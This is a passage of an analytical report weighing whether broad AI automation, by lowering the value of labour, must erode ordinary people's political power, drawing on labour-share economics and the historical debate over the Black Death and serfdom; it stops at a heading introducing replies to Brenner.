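# Must a collapse in the value of labour from AI erode ordinary people's political power?

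## The question and the plague comparison

People whose work others need have bargaining power. They can strike, change employers or refuse to serve, so those who depend on them have reason to keep them content. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may one day do most economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, which this report calls broad automation. Many writers infer that ordinary people would then lose political power along with their economic importance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that once production and military strength no longer depend on a country's population, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for the people machines displace. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad.

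No society has lived through broad automation, so the argument relies on history. The closest historical dispute is about the opposite case, a sudden shortage of labour. Between 1347 and the early 1350s, the plague known as the Black Death killed perhaps two in five Europeans and made labour scarce. Peasants in much of Western Europe afterwards earned more and shed their legal bonds to lords, but in much of Europe east of the river Elbe, lords later tied peasants to the land.

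Historians have drawn opposite lessons from the Black Death. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, describe a line of work going back to the economist Douglass North in which more expensive labour itself brought about new institutions in western Europe. Scheidel (2021), in *Beyond technology and wages*, looks at both western and eastern Europe and concludes that the results "depended entirely on prevailing power structures". If North is right, a collapse in the value of labour should worry anyone who works for a living, whereas if Scheidel is right, its effects will depend on who holds power when it comes.

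### The value of labour, the labour share and wages

Discussions of AI often confuse three quantities that can move in different directions. The value of labour is what an extra hour of human work adds to output. It caps the wage, since an employer won't keep paying $30 for an hour of work that brings in $25. The wage is what the worker actually gets, which may be less than the cap. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital and land.

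Simple arithmetic connects the last two. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, build on this identity to show that a falling share and rising wages are compatible. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output per hour of work and workers receive 60% of it. Automation then cuts their share to 50%. What happens to the wage depends on how much more the economy produces:

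| | Output per hour | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 | 60% | $60 |
| After, with a large productivity gain | $150 | 50% | $75 |
| After, with a small productivity gain | $110 | 50% | $55 |

Workers in the middle row have a smaller share but more money. Those in the bottom row have a smaller share and less money, which is the danger with what economists call "so-so" automation, where machines displace workers but barely raise productivity.

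Autor and Kausik think the rich countries have been closer to the middle row. They estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, a lower labour share would have meant a higher average wage, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. These estimates are less certain than the identity. Autor and Kausik hold general productivity fixed and ask how a different labour share would change output. In the family of equations they use, the answer depends on the units used to measure capital, and recording the same machines in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can reverse the sign. The result also assumes competitive markets. Where the share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

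Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) are less hopeful about the middle row. They argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough extra hiring elsewhere in the economy, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot push for their share of the gains. This complicates the question because it makes power one of the causes of wages, so a fall in pay might result from an earlier loss of power.

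Recent American figures fit the pattern of workers receiving a smaller share of output but slightly higher pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in nonfarm business received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Their real hourly compensation still rose 0.7% over the year. By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That share now looks likely to be below 50% for 2026 as a whole, which would be the first time in annual records going back to 1929.

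In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Krugman (2026) expects AI to push labour's share of income down faster, partly because money that might have built houses or factories goes into data centres, which employ very few people. He foresees slower wage growth, possibly falling real wages, and probably no mass unemployment. Income from capital goes disproportionately to a small and very rich group, so he worries that a falling labour share will increase that group's political dominance, even if workers are still needed and employed.

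### What broad automation would do to each

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) surveys the standard models of automation and growth and finds that in all of them labour's share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do whatever people do and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians because there are more of them. The main thing that could prevent this is a preference for things that people value only if a person makes them, such as live concerts. The essay shows that even a mild preference could in principle keep labour's share up, because machine-made goods would become so plentiful that nobody would want more of them. But it concludes that this will probably not be enough, since other things will stay scarce too, including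 the time to enjoy concerts.

The effect on wages is more disputed and depends largely on how closely AI substitutes for people. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the labour share falls whenever AI can replace workers fairly easily, but wages fall only when the replacement is close to perfect. Broad automation approaches perfect replacement, and two forecasts of wages in that case conflict.

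Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". In the long run output takes roughly the form

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the whole human workforce measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A person earns the value of the compute that he or she saves. That is more than nothing, because compute is costly. But *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not, so the labour share goes to zero while the wage levels off.

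Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up better paid than before AGI. Some of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much to stay. He notes that this holds for workers' total pay but not for every trade. If AI suddenly learns a skill, the pay of people who live by that skill can drop overnight.

However, the zone without AI needs land and energy, and it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he thinks the damage would be limited because AGI also helps to expand their supply. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes the scarcity more seriously. He compares adding AGI workers to adding people to a country with a fixed amount of farmland. Each extra worker contributes less,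 and technical progress can outweigh this effect for a while but not for ever. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. He offers these as guesses and adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Both forecasts assume AGI. Nearer-term projections vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios, and in the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

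For political power, Restrepo's equation matters more than his wage forecast. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by *A* × *H*, which is exactly the total wage bill. If wages made up 1% of national income, a permanent general strike would reduce output by 1%. Today the loss would be far greater than the labour share, because production needs both people and machines. Restrepo remarks that if half of us stopped working the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Workers could therefore be better paid than ever and still have almost no leverage from striking. A "collapse in the value of labour" can mean two things, either of which would weaken the strike. In Barnett's forecast an hour of work becomes worth very little, while in Restrepo's it keeps its price but labour becomes a tiny share of what the economy produces.

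### Four kinds of political power

A strike is one form of leverage, the ability to impose a cost on the powerful by withholding work, taxes, obedience, votes or military service. Leverage is a means, and "political power" in this debate covers at least four things that people might use it to get or keep:

- Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms from an employer, landlord or lord. It rests largely on the outside option, the best a worker can get by leaving.
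- Personal freedom is the right to move, marry, change work and own property without a superior's permission.
- Formal political rights are legal entitlements such as voting, standing for office and forming associations.
- Influence over policy is the degree to which what a government does responds to what ordinary people want.

The value of people's labour and their political power often diverge. A pensioner in a democracy has no labour to withhold, but she votes, moves where she likes and belongs to a group that politicians court. English peasants in 1381 had more bargaining power than their grandparents but no say over the heavy taxes that helped drive them to revolt. According to a figure that Scheidel cites, enslaved people made up about half of all private wealth in the American South in 1860. Their labour was very valuable, which gave slaveholders a reason to keep them enslaved.

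Broad automation would affect the four very differently. It would reduce workers' bargaining power almost by definition, because an employer who can use a cheaper machine loses little when a worker quits. Whether people would also lose personal freedom, the vote and influence over policy is an empirical question. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from writers who show that workers would lose bargaining power and then write as though they had shown the other losses too.

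### Three strengths of the claim

The claim also comes in different strengths. The strongest version, which the word "must" implies, is that a large fall in the value of labour always erodes ordinary people's power. One clear case of a population that became economically dispensable but kept its rights and influence would refute this version.

A weaker version of the claim is that falling labour value erodes power unless some other leverage replaces it. The replacement might be votes that still decide who governs, broad ownership of capital, or soldiers who will not fire on their neighbours. Autor and Kausik seem to mean something like this. They observe that economies rich in minerals tend to have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom, but they also point to Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund. This claim is more plausible than the unconditional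 one but harder to test, because wherever people keep their power, a defender can usually find some replacement after the fact. The test is fair only if one names the replacement in advance and checks that it does not itself depend on people's work.

The opposite view is that the value of labour has no independent effect on people's power, and that any apparent effect comes from something else, such as how courts and assemblies are organised or who controls armed force. Scheidel's "entirely" comes close to this view for the aftermath of the plague, although elsewhere in the same essay he warns against privileging any one factor. Proving this view takes more than showing that institutions matter. It requires finding places with similar institutions and distributions of force where the value of labour changed and people's power did not.

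### What the plague did

The plague reached Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and spread across the continent over the next five years. Estimates of the dead range from about 30% to 60% of the population. Jedwab and colleagues favour a figure near 40%, the population-weighted average across 274 localities. They put the toll at around 50% in Italy, 55% in England, and 20–35% in the Low Countries, Central Europe and Portugal. The toll in Eastern Europe cannot be estimated from the sources, so it is open to dispute whether East and West lost similar shares of their people.

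Labour became scarce at once, but real pay often fell at first. Harvests rotted and trade broke down. Fewer goods reached the market while the survivors held more coin per head, so prices rose sharply. Between 1348 and 1350 consumer prices rose 27% in England and 19% in northern Italy. For labouring households, this mainly meant more expensive grain and bread. English wage controls, which began in 1349, held money wages down, and real wages (what the money would buy) fell by about 20% in two years. With pay frozen, a 27% rise in prices would cut real wages by 21%, so prices alone can account for the loss. In Florence, where urban wages were free to move, the real pay of unskilled workers rose 87% over the same two years.

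The prosperity usually associated with the plague's survivors came in the following decades. By 1400 real wages had climbed steeply in England and northern Italy, but in Spain they fell until the end of the century. Spain had been short of people even before the plague, and the further loss seems to have disrupted farming and trade more than it improved anyone's bargaining position. Scarce labour is therefore not always valuable, since an hour of work is worth little without a functioning market for what it produces. The wage evidence is also limited, because it comes from large building projects and large farms and does not record how many hours or days people worked.

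Most peasants did not live by wages, and for many the law mattered as much as the market. Serfdom was a legal condition in which peasants owed a lord work or dues and could not leave without his permission. It cut the link between what a peasant's labour was worth and what he received, because he could not lawfully leave to accept a better offer from a neighbouring lord. In the West, serfdom decayed over several decades after the plague. East of the Elbe, mainly from the late fifteenth century to the eighteenth, lords imposed or tightened it in what historians call the second serfdom. Scheidel describes landlords there colluding to hold wages down by restricting workers' movement. More than a century separates the Black Death from most of the eastern legislation, which makes it hard to explain the legislation as a simple effect of the plague.

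### Where the comparison breaks down

The plague raised the value of labour, at least in the places where markets recovered, and AI would lower it. Even if scarce labour freed the peasants of the West, abundant labour would not necessarily take away their descendants' freedom. The shortage may have helped people win rights that later gained the support of courts, habits and committed defenders, and that support could preserve the rights after labour loses its value. It is equally possible that rights would be lost faster than they were won.

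Reversing the plague comparison works even less well for eastern Europe, where lords bound peasants to the land because they wanted the peasants' work and would otherwise have had to bid for it. An owner of machines that work more cheaply than people has no such motive, so second serfdom is a poor model of what a powerful elite would do to people whose labour it does not want. Neglect or exclusion seems a more natural fear than bondage, and the plague offers no example of either on a comparable scale.

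The two shocks also differ in who controls them. Nobody chose where the plague struck, and Jedwab and colleagues find that a city's death rate was unrelated to its size, density or access to trade. The plague killed people but left land, livestock and buildings intact, so each survivor had more to work with. Companies and governments do choose how to build AI and where to use it, and the owners of the new machines may gain power from the same change that takes it away from workers.

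Finally, medieval peasants had few formal political rights to begin with, so the plague could mostly change their bargaining power and personal freedom. There is plenty of historical evidence about those two effects, but much less about whether people who already vote would keep the vote, or still gain anything from it, after their work no longer mattered.

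## The view that political power follows the value of labour

Economic historians developed this view to explain the end of serfdom in western Europe. Labour became scarce, lords had to compete for peasants, and the competition made it impossible to hold peasants by law. Writers on AI apply the same reasoning to a fall in the value of labour. They ask what modern states need from their citizens, and what would happen to citizens' power if machines supplied it instead.

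### From deaths to wages to freedom

The Cambridge historian Michael Postan gave the classic account of the medieval version. Munro explains in *Postan, Population, and Prices in Late-Medieval England and Flanders* that Postan started from the ratio of people to land. When population grew and farming methods stayed much the same, each extra worker added less to the harvest and grain prices rose. Real wages rose and rents dropped when population fell.

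Postan thought that this ratio governed peasants' freedom as well as their pay. Brenner (1976) rejects that claim in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, but quotes Postan's words for it. Postan attributed changes in lords' demands for labour to "the ordinary interplay of supply and demand". In the thirteenth century, peasants were competing for scarce land, so they had to accept heavier duties and a lower legal status. After the plague, lords were short of tenants and found that the best way to keep them was "to lower rents and release servile obligations".

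North and Thomas (1971), in *The Rise and Fall of the Manorial System*, set out the steps in more detail:

1. Famine and then plague left farms empty, which made an extra worker more valuable.
2. Lords tried to fill the empty farms on the old terms. They also backed laws such as England's Statute of Labourers, which capped wages.
3. Peasants ran away or refused orders, and lords who needed tenants took in the runaways. A lord who insisted on the old terms lost his people to a neighbour who did not.
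4. To keep tenants, lords cut rents and replaced labour duties with one fixed payment, usually under a lease for life.
5. Plague kept coming back, so the population did not recover for several generations. By then the life leases had become custom, and tenants could pass their land on to their children. Prices rose in the sixteenth century while the payments stayed fixed, and by 1600 the payments were trivial.

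The fifth step matters most for AI because it explains how a temporary bargaining advantage could become a lasting right. North and Thomas distinguish the terms of particular agreements, which change fairly quickly with prices, from the basic rules of property, which custom protects. Enough small changes in the terms eventually put pressure on the rules.

Good evidence supports parts of this chain. Like North and Thomas, Munro (2013), in *Late-Medieval Agriculture*, describes lords leasing out their home farms and no longer needing unpaid labour. Despite the wage caps, Munro reports, carpenters on various Winchester manors usually earned four pence a day by the 1360s and 1370s, a third more than the statute allowed. Haddock and Kiesling restate the general argument in terms of property rights. They argue that the plague raised the value of labour and skill, and that workers therefore gained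 stronger rights over their own work.

But the process was slow. By Munro's dating, lords gave up their home farms mainly between the 1380s and the 1440s, and many farm labourers did not get higher pay until after 1410. It took until about 1500 for serfdom to almost vanish from western Europe. That left time for other causes to act. Grain and wool prices fell while wages and other costs rose, which made home farms unprofitable. Kings in England and France also declined to help lords hold their peasants down, partly because they feared more revolts and did not want the lords to grow stronger. Munro is also less confident than North and Thomas that the peasants ended up secure. Many English tenants gained personal freedom but lost the hereditary hold on their land that they had enjoyed in practice as serfs.

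### The thirteenth century as a test

A period when labour lost value would be a more useful precedent for AI than the plague, and Postan thinks medieval Europe had one, as do North and Thomas. Population grew through the thirteenth century until good land ran out. Meanwhile, inflation reduced the real value of the fixed money payments that many peasants made in place of labour. According to North and Thomas, lords responded by taking their land back into direct management and demanding labour again, in larger amounts and on more exact terms. If they are right, peasants lost freedom as their labour became cheaper, which is the pattern people worry about with AI.

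Munro doubts that it happened on any scale. He can see why lords would have wanted to tighten serfdom, but says that Postan never produced substantial evidence that they did. He relies on estimates by the historian Bruce Campbell, who reckons that only about a third of English people were unfree around 1300, and that labour services made up roughly 12% of what lords of non-church manors received in rents and services. Campbell also estimates how much of the national income went to lords:

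| | Population of England | Lords' share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 1086 | 2.25 million | 25% |
| 1300 | 4.25 million | 14% |

The population nearly doubled and the lords' share fell by almost half. Custom had fixed many rents, so tenants received much of the gain when land became more valuable. These figures are rough, and the two dates are too far apart to isolate what happened in the thirteenth century. Peasants may also have become poorer as their plots shrank. Still, it is hard to see in these figures the general weakening of peasants relative to lords that Postan's account implies. The medieval evidence is therefore weak support for the claim that people lose power when their labour loses value, which is the direction that matters for AI.

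### What scarcity could not do alone

North and Thomas write that only an effective central authority, of the kind they believe eastern Europe developed, could have stopped lords from competing for scarce workers. Their claim that scarce labour frees people therefore applies only where nobody can make the lords keep to a common policy.

North and Thomas treat serfdom as a kind of contract, in which peasants gave labour and received protection and justice. Fenoaltea (1975), in *The Rise and Fall of A Theoretical Model*, brings historical evidence against this picture of serfdom as voluntary and non-exploitative. If serfdom was a bargain, a labour shortage improves the peasant's terms, but if it depended on force, a shortage also gives the lord more reason to use force, because each runaway is a greater loss to him. English lords seem to have felt both pressures. Many offered better terms,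 but after the plague some tried to strengthen serfdom, according to the historians Munro surveys.

### What states need from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish two ways in which people keep governments and economies working roughly in their interest. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because governments and economies cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second influence is stronger than anyone notices, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

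They identify several things that states have needed from ordinary people, and argue that AI could replace each of them.

States that wanted productive economies needed educated workers, which gave them a reason to build schools and, in time, to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. An economy that runs on AI could grow without the state educating its people.

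A government funded by taxes on its people's earnings has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If AI produces most of the output, it will also generate most of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Scholars disagree about how much oil weakens democracy.

**Military and police service.** A ruler who badly mistreats the population that soldiers come from risks having those soldiers rebel or stand aside while others rebel. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would remove both checks, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grew.

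Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them, and the officials who apply the law use their own judgement. A state with AI administrators and cheap monitoring would need less cooperation from either group. If the government controlled its AI administrators successfully, they would not object to a policy on grounds of conscience or build a following of their own.

AI need not replace workers and soldiers at the same time. A country could automate its offices but keep a human army for decades, so workers would lose leverage while soldiers kept theirs. The military step of the argument also concerns who can use force and has little to do with wages, and someone could accept it while rejecting the rest.

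Governments would have strong reasons to take all of these steps anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states, lower administrative costs and the appeal of tighter control to push governments toward AI, so citizens could lose power without anyone intending it.

### What would happen to elections

Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight bodies would still meet but would struggle to follow what the systems were doing. Since citizens would contribute little in taxes or work, a government would lose little by ignoring them or restricting their liberties.

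This view does not explain why people whose labour loses its value would also lose the power of their votes. A politician who wants to be re-elected needs votes, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. If elections remain free and decide who governs, voters can punish a government that neglects them whether or not they have jobs. The view therefore needs a further assumption, that presidents who lose elections leave office only because staying would bring strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who will not obey, all of which AI would make less of a threat. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but losing presidents may also leave because courts, parties and officials expect them to, or because they hope to win next time. Kulveit and colleagues show how AI could weaken the threat of strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedience, but they do not show how much rulers' acceptance of election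 results depends on that threat.

### How the losses would feed one another

A healthy government might restrain a harmful economy, and public opinion might restrain both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. For decades tobacco companies used their profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a company that replaces its workers with AI could spend part of its higher profits on lobbying against regulation and winning over the public, which would make further replacement easier. Meanwhile, people might get more of their news, entertainment and even friendship from AI systems, which could make it harder for them to organise.

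Proponents of this view see a problem with the usual remedy, which is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. It would protect people from poverty, but they would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue as it has in the past. People would therefore rely more on their political power when that power may also be weakening.

The argument about feedback is qualitative, however, and it works in both directions. If power in one area spreads to others, voters who still control their government could use that control to break up companies or give the public a share in them, which would strengthen the voters' position further. The feedback makes the first moves very important, but it does not determine whom they favour.

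### The incentive to invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on what states and companies spend on people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the organisation keeps its power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. Schools, salaries and support for the unemployed would no longer pay for themselves, so Drago and Laine expect powerful organisations to stop providing them.

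Drago and Laine also describe how this might begin. Companies first hire fewer junior staff, because AI can do entry-level work cheaply and a hiring freeze causes less trouble than layoffs. As the systems improve, the cuts move up toward senior management. Eventually, people with money can get results without hiring anyone. Drago and Laine think this would remove one of the main ways outsiders have gained power. Investors today must seek out talented people, who are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to do as they are told, whereas anyone with enough money could run more copies of a talented AI.

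The argument about education is persuasive, since a government with no economic use for engineers has one less reason to train them. It is less clear that people would go without support. Drago and Laine themselves list three causes for states' growing concern for their people over the past few centuries: moral and political ideas from the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentive to have a productive population. AI would remove the third but greatly increase the second. Because income would be much larger, supporting people would take a much smaller share of it, so even weak moral or electoral pressure might be enough. Modern democracies already spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work again. This is only partial evidence, since pensioners earned many of their claims while they worked and live among relatives who still work.

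Their second reason for looking after people is that it affects who holds power, including through elections. Drago and Laine suspect that politics will be among the careers AI changes least, because most people will want a human in the job and because politicians set the rules. If so, voters would keep some control over the people who decide how to share the wealth. Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable. They propose developing technology that assists workers instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions.

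### Democracy as a recent exception

Another reason some people doubt that voters would keep their power is that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy was rare until the last two hundred. Some ancient Greek cities came close to it for a couple of centuries and then lost it. These dates alone are weak evidence that modern democracy won't last, because some social changes vanish after two centuries while others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, last far longer. There is more reason to worry if the economic conditions that helped democracy spread are themselves temporary.

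In an influential account of those conditions, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, and give way when resisting looks more dangerous than conceding. Industrialisation made democracy less threatening to elites and resistance more dangerous. A car factory is harder to redistribute than a great estate, because dividing it up tends to ruin it and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from having educated workers, so they had less to fear from a government that taxed them to pay for schools. But they had more to fear from unrest, because crowds could gather quickly in cities, stoppages spread along supply chains, and governments that wanted mass armies had to arm the population.

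Broad automation could undo much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, because most people might live on welfare payments, fortunes would have little visible connection to anyone's work, and redistributing them would do less damage to production. Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain why governments would have less reason to listen to ordinary people, but on this account wealthy people would also have a stronger motive to take decisions away from voters.

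As a prediction, this view has two weaknesses. First, democracy spread alongside mass literacy, nationalism and large wars as well as industry, and their effects are very hard to separate. Second, the view explains why elites grant the vote, but taking it away from people who already have it is a different task. Someone has to organise it, and others may defend the existing rules for reasons unrelated to their jobs.

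### Mutual dependence between classes

Carvalho argues that the moral case for equality may depend on economics. Owners of capital, skilled professionals and labourers have always needed one another. In his worst case, AI and humanoid robots end this dependence, and the rich withdraw into isolated households where machines supply whatever they want. Carvalho thinks that democratic institutions rest on empathy and national identity as well as mutual need, and that all three would fail together. If he is right, the moral ideas on Drago and Laine's list might not survive once the incentives had gone. But this is a conjecture, and people do feel obligations toward children, the disabled and the very old without needing their labour.

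He also suggests that the leverage workers lose, the power to withhold something essential, might pass to the owners of the machines. A few AI companies could cut off a country's access to systems its economy depended on, which he compares to calling a national strike.

Carvalho's historical examples fit the value-of-labour view less well than his forecast does. He says that the advanced economies built their welfare states to ward off socialist revolution. If so, workers won pensions and public healthcare at least partly because they were dangerous rather than because they were productive. He also recalls that the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, lost their social position once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. Their skill in fighting had lost its value, which suggests that military usefulness can matter as much as economic usefulness.

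### Why did indispensable peasants have so few rights?

All of these arguments assume that people get power from being needed. But being needed explains only a limited kind of good treatment. A farmer who needs a horse will feed it and call the vet, but he will also fence it in. Similarly, an employer or a state that needs workers has reason to keep them alive, healthy and perhaps trained, but no reason to let them leave or vote. Workers can gain rights from being needed only if they can withhold their labour and survive while they do so.

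Peasants are the obvious counterexample to the idea that being indispensable is enough to give people political power. For most of recorded history they grew nearly all the food, paid most of the taxes and filled many of the armies. No ruling class could have survived without them. Yet they rarely had any say in government, and many could not leave their village without permission. Brenner cites Postan's own estimate that English lords took about half of what an unfree peasant produced.

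Defenders of the medieval version can reply, in part, that Postan, like North and Thomas, was concerned with the value of one more worker, which can be low even when workers as a whole are essential. In the crowded England of 1300, a lord who lost a tenant could easily find another. This explains why a single peasant had little bargaining power, but not why peasants were often unfree even when they were scarce. Munro describes the historian Marc Bloch's theory that serfdom arose in the early Middle Ages because labour was scarce and landowners wanted to keep it.

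The answer helps Kulveit and colleagues even less, because their argument is about how much a state depends on its citizens as a whole, and pre-industrial states depended on theirs almost completely.

A better reply is that peasants were needed but could not easily act together. They lived in scattered villages, and a family that stopped work at harvest time risked its own food for the year. Industry brought thousands of workers together in large factories, many of them in cities close to the seat of government. A strike by a few hundred railway or power station workers could bring an entire region to a halt. On this reply, workers gained political power when their labour was essential and they could withdraw it together, which happened on a large scale only in the last two centuries.

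The reply defends a weaker version of the view, in which valuable labour gives people power only if they are also organised. Valuable labour may still be necessary for power, and pessimists about AI need only that claim. If a strike works only when workers are both essential and organised, then even the best-organised union's strikes will fail once its members are no longer essential. Peasants are not a counterexample to this version, because they show only that people can be needed without having power.

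However, the reply covers only the leverage that comes from withholding labour. Extending it to all political power would require showing that votes, courts and the threat of revolt would also fail once strikes had failed. Drago and Laine call labour most people's main lever of power. They may be right about the present, but people who lost that lever might still have others that work.

### What would count against the view

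The strongest evidence against the medieval version would be a region where labour became scarce and peasants lost their freedom. Parts of eastern Europe seem to fit, and North and Thomas explain them through their exception for a strong central authority. The exception is fair only if historians can show that this authority was operating before the lords tightened their control over the peasants. If the main evidence for the authority is that the peasants ended up unfree, the argument is circular.

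Testing the AI version would require a country where most output and most public revenue had stopped depending on citizens' work at least a generation earlier. If its citizens could still vote governments out and win policies that the owners of the machines opposed, the strongest version of the claim would be false. If only competitive elections protected them, defenders could still hold the weaker version, but they would have to accept that votes can remain effective without economic pressure behind them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

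Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. These figures would show whether people were still needed, but researchers would have to measure people's political power separately, for instance by how often policy changes when public opinion does.

Delays also make the view harder to test. After the Black Death, more than thirty years passed before lords leased out their home farms on a large scale, and it took about a century and a half for serfdom to nearly disappear from the West. If political power responds as slowly to a fall in the value of labour, a country could automate most of its work and still hold meaningful elections for decades, even if the pessimists are right.

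## The view that institutions and organisation decide

Other scholars give the value of labour a smaller role. They think that how a labour shortage or surplus affects people depends on institutions, meaning the laws, courts, assemblies, elections and organisations that settle who may decide what. Well-organised people can benefit from a shortage and may come through a surplus unharmed, while badly organised people can lose in both cases. This view offers more hope about AI than the previous one, because people who lose their jobs can still vote.

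### The same plague with opposite results

The historian Robert Brenner gave the best-known statement of this view in a 1976 article that started the Brenner debate. He compared regions where population fell similarly after the plague but peasants fared very differently. While serfdom was dying out in the West, lords in Pomerania, Brandenburg, East Prussia and Poland were imposing it on what had been some of Europe's freest peasants. Brenner concluded that a fall in population cannot explain why the regions diverged.

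He also noticed that historians were using the shortage of tenants to explain both better terms in the West and bondage in the East. The shortage explains what peasants and lords each wanted, but not which side got its way.

Western lords tried coercion too. After the Black Death, English lords charged villagers much more for permission to leave and pursued runaways harder, and it was not clear until 1400 that they had failed. In Catalonia, an assembly of landlords, clergy and leading townsmen passed laws restricting peasants' movement, and the lords still looked capable of winning well after 1450. The peasants raised armies, and a settlement in 1486 gave them their freedom and permanent rights to their land in return for fixed dues.

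Brenner's most useful case for thinking about AI comes from the thirteenth century, when population was growing and labour was getting cheaper. He accepts Postan's view, which Munro doubts, that English lords tightened their control over peasants in this period. But around Paris, the most densely populated region in France, peasants won their freedom during the same century, even though labour was cheap. From then on they owed a fixed customary rent, which a lord could not raise however many people wanted the land.

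The comparison shows only that a fall in population was not enough to free peasants. Scarce labour may still have helped them wherever they could take advantage of it, so Brenner goes further than his evidence allows when he writes that class structures, as a rule, do not change in response to population or trade.

### Villages west and east of the Elbe

Brenner thought the results depended on class relations: who controlled the land, what lords could take from the people who worked it, and how well each side could organise to change those terms. He developed the argument mainly by comparing the two halves of Germany.

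Western German villagers had to co-operate to farm. They shared grazing land, agreed on which crops to rotate, and defended their common rights against lords. Once organised, they demanded more, and won fixed rents and the right to pass on their holdings. Many villages replaced the lord's mayor with magistrates they elected themselves, and some even chose their priest. They made lords recognise these gains in written charters. Many western villages also had two or more lords, which gave peasants more freedom to act.

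In the east, lords had led the settlement of the land. Colonists laid out large strips of farmland, often directly behind each house, so neighbours had less need to work together. Most villages had no common land and only one lord. The official who had founded the village for the lord usually went on running it, and his post was sometimes hereditary. Historians have found very few charters. Brenner argues that when lords began to restrict peasants' freedom, eastern villagers had little organisation to resist with.

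A revolt in East Prussia in 1525 fits this explanation. It centred on Samland, one of the few districts that German colonisation had largely bypassed, where the older village communities survived. The local nobility was also unusually weak. The revolt failed, as most large peasant revolts did, and Brenner credits the freedom of western peasants more to slow, village-by-village resistance than to such revolts.

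Many historians instead explain the difference by the weakness of eastern towns, which gave peasants fewer places to escape to. Brenner doubts this because towns held more than a tenth of the population in only a few regions, their guilds kept newcomers out of many trades, and the Catalan peasants won without much help from them. Bosshart and Dittmar (2022) give towns a larger role, arguing that the plague shifted income toward towns in German-speaking Europe and set off conflicts between towns and lords. Self-governing towns developed in the politically fragmented west, but east of the Elbe powerful lords recovered money and authority and towns declined. That regional split predicts where lords later adopted coercive farm labour. On either account, political arrangements from before the plague shaped what came after it.

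### Kings, landlords and parliaments

Brenner also compared England with France, and explained how English peasants could gain their freedom and still lose their hold on the land. Lords added many of the holdings that the plague had emptied to their own estates. They also claimed the right to charge whatever they liked when a holding changed hands, which could force a family out. Peasants rebelled in the 1530s and 1549, partly over these charges, and lost. By the end of the seventeenth century landlords controlled perhaps 70–75% of England's farmland.

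The French crown made it legally difficult for lords to take over abandoned peasant holdings. Brenner thinks it did so because it was competing with the lords for what peasants produced. A peasant who paid less rent could pay more tax, so the king had a financial reason to defend him against his landlord. Several princes in western Germany followed the same policy, and peasants there came to control up to 90% of the land. The English crown depended more on the landlords, who were also strong in Parliament.

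England's more representative government therefore did little for people it did not represent. That is mildly encouraging for modern voters, who are represented. The French case is less encouraging. The king protected peasants because he could tax their work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that kind of dependence.

### The replies to Brenner

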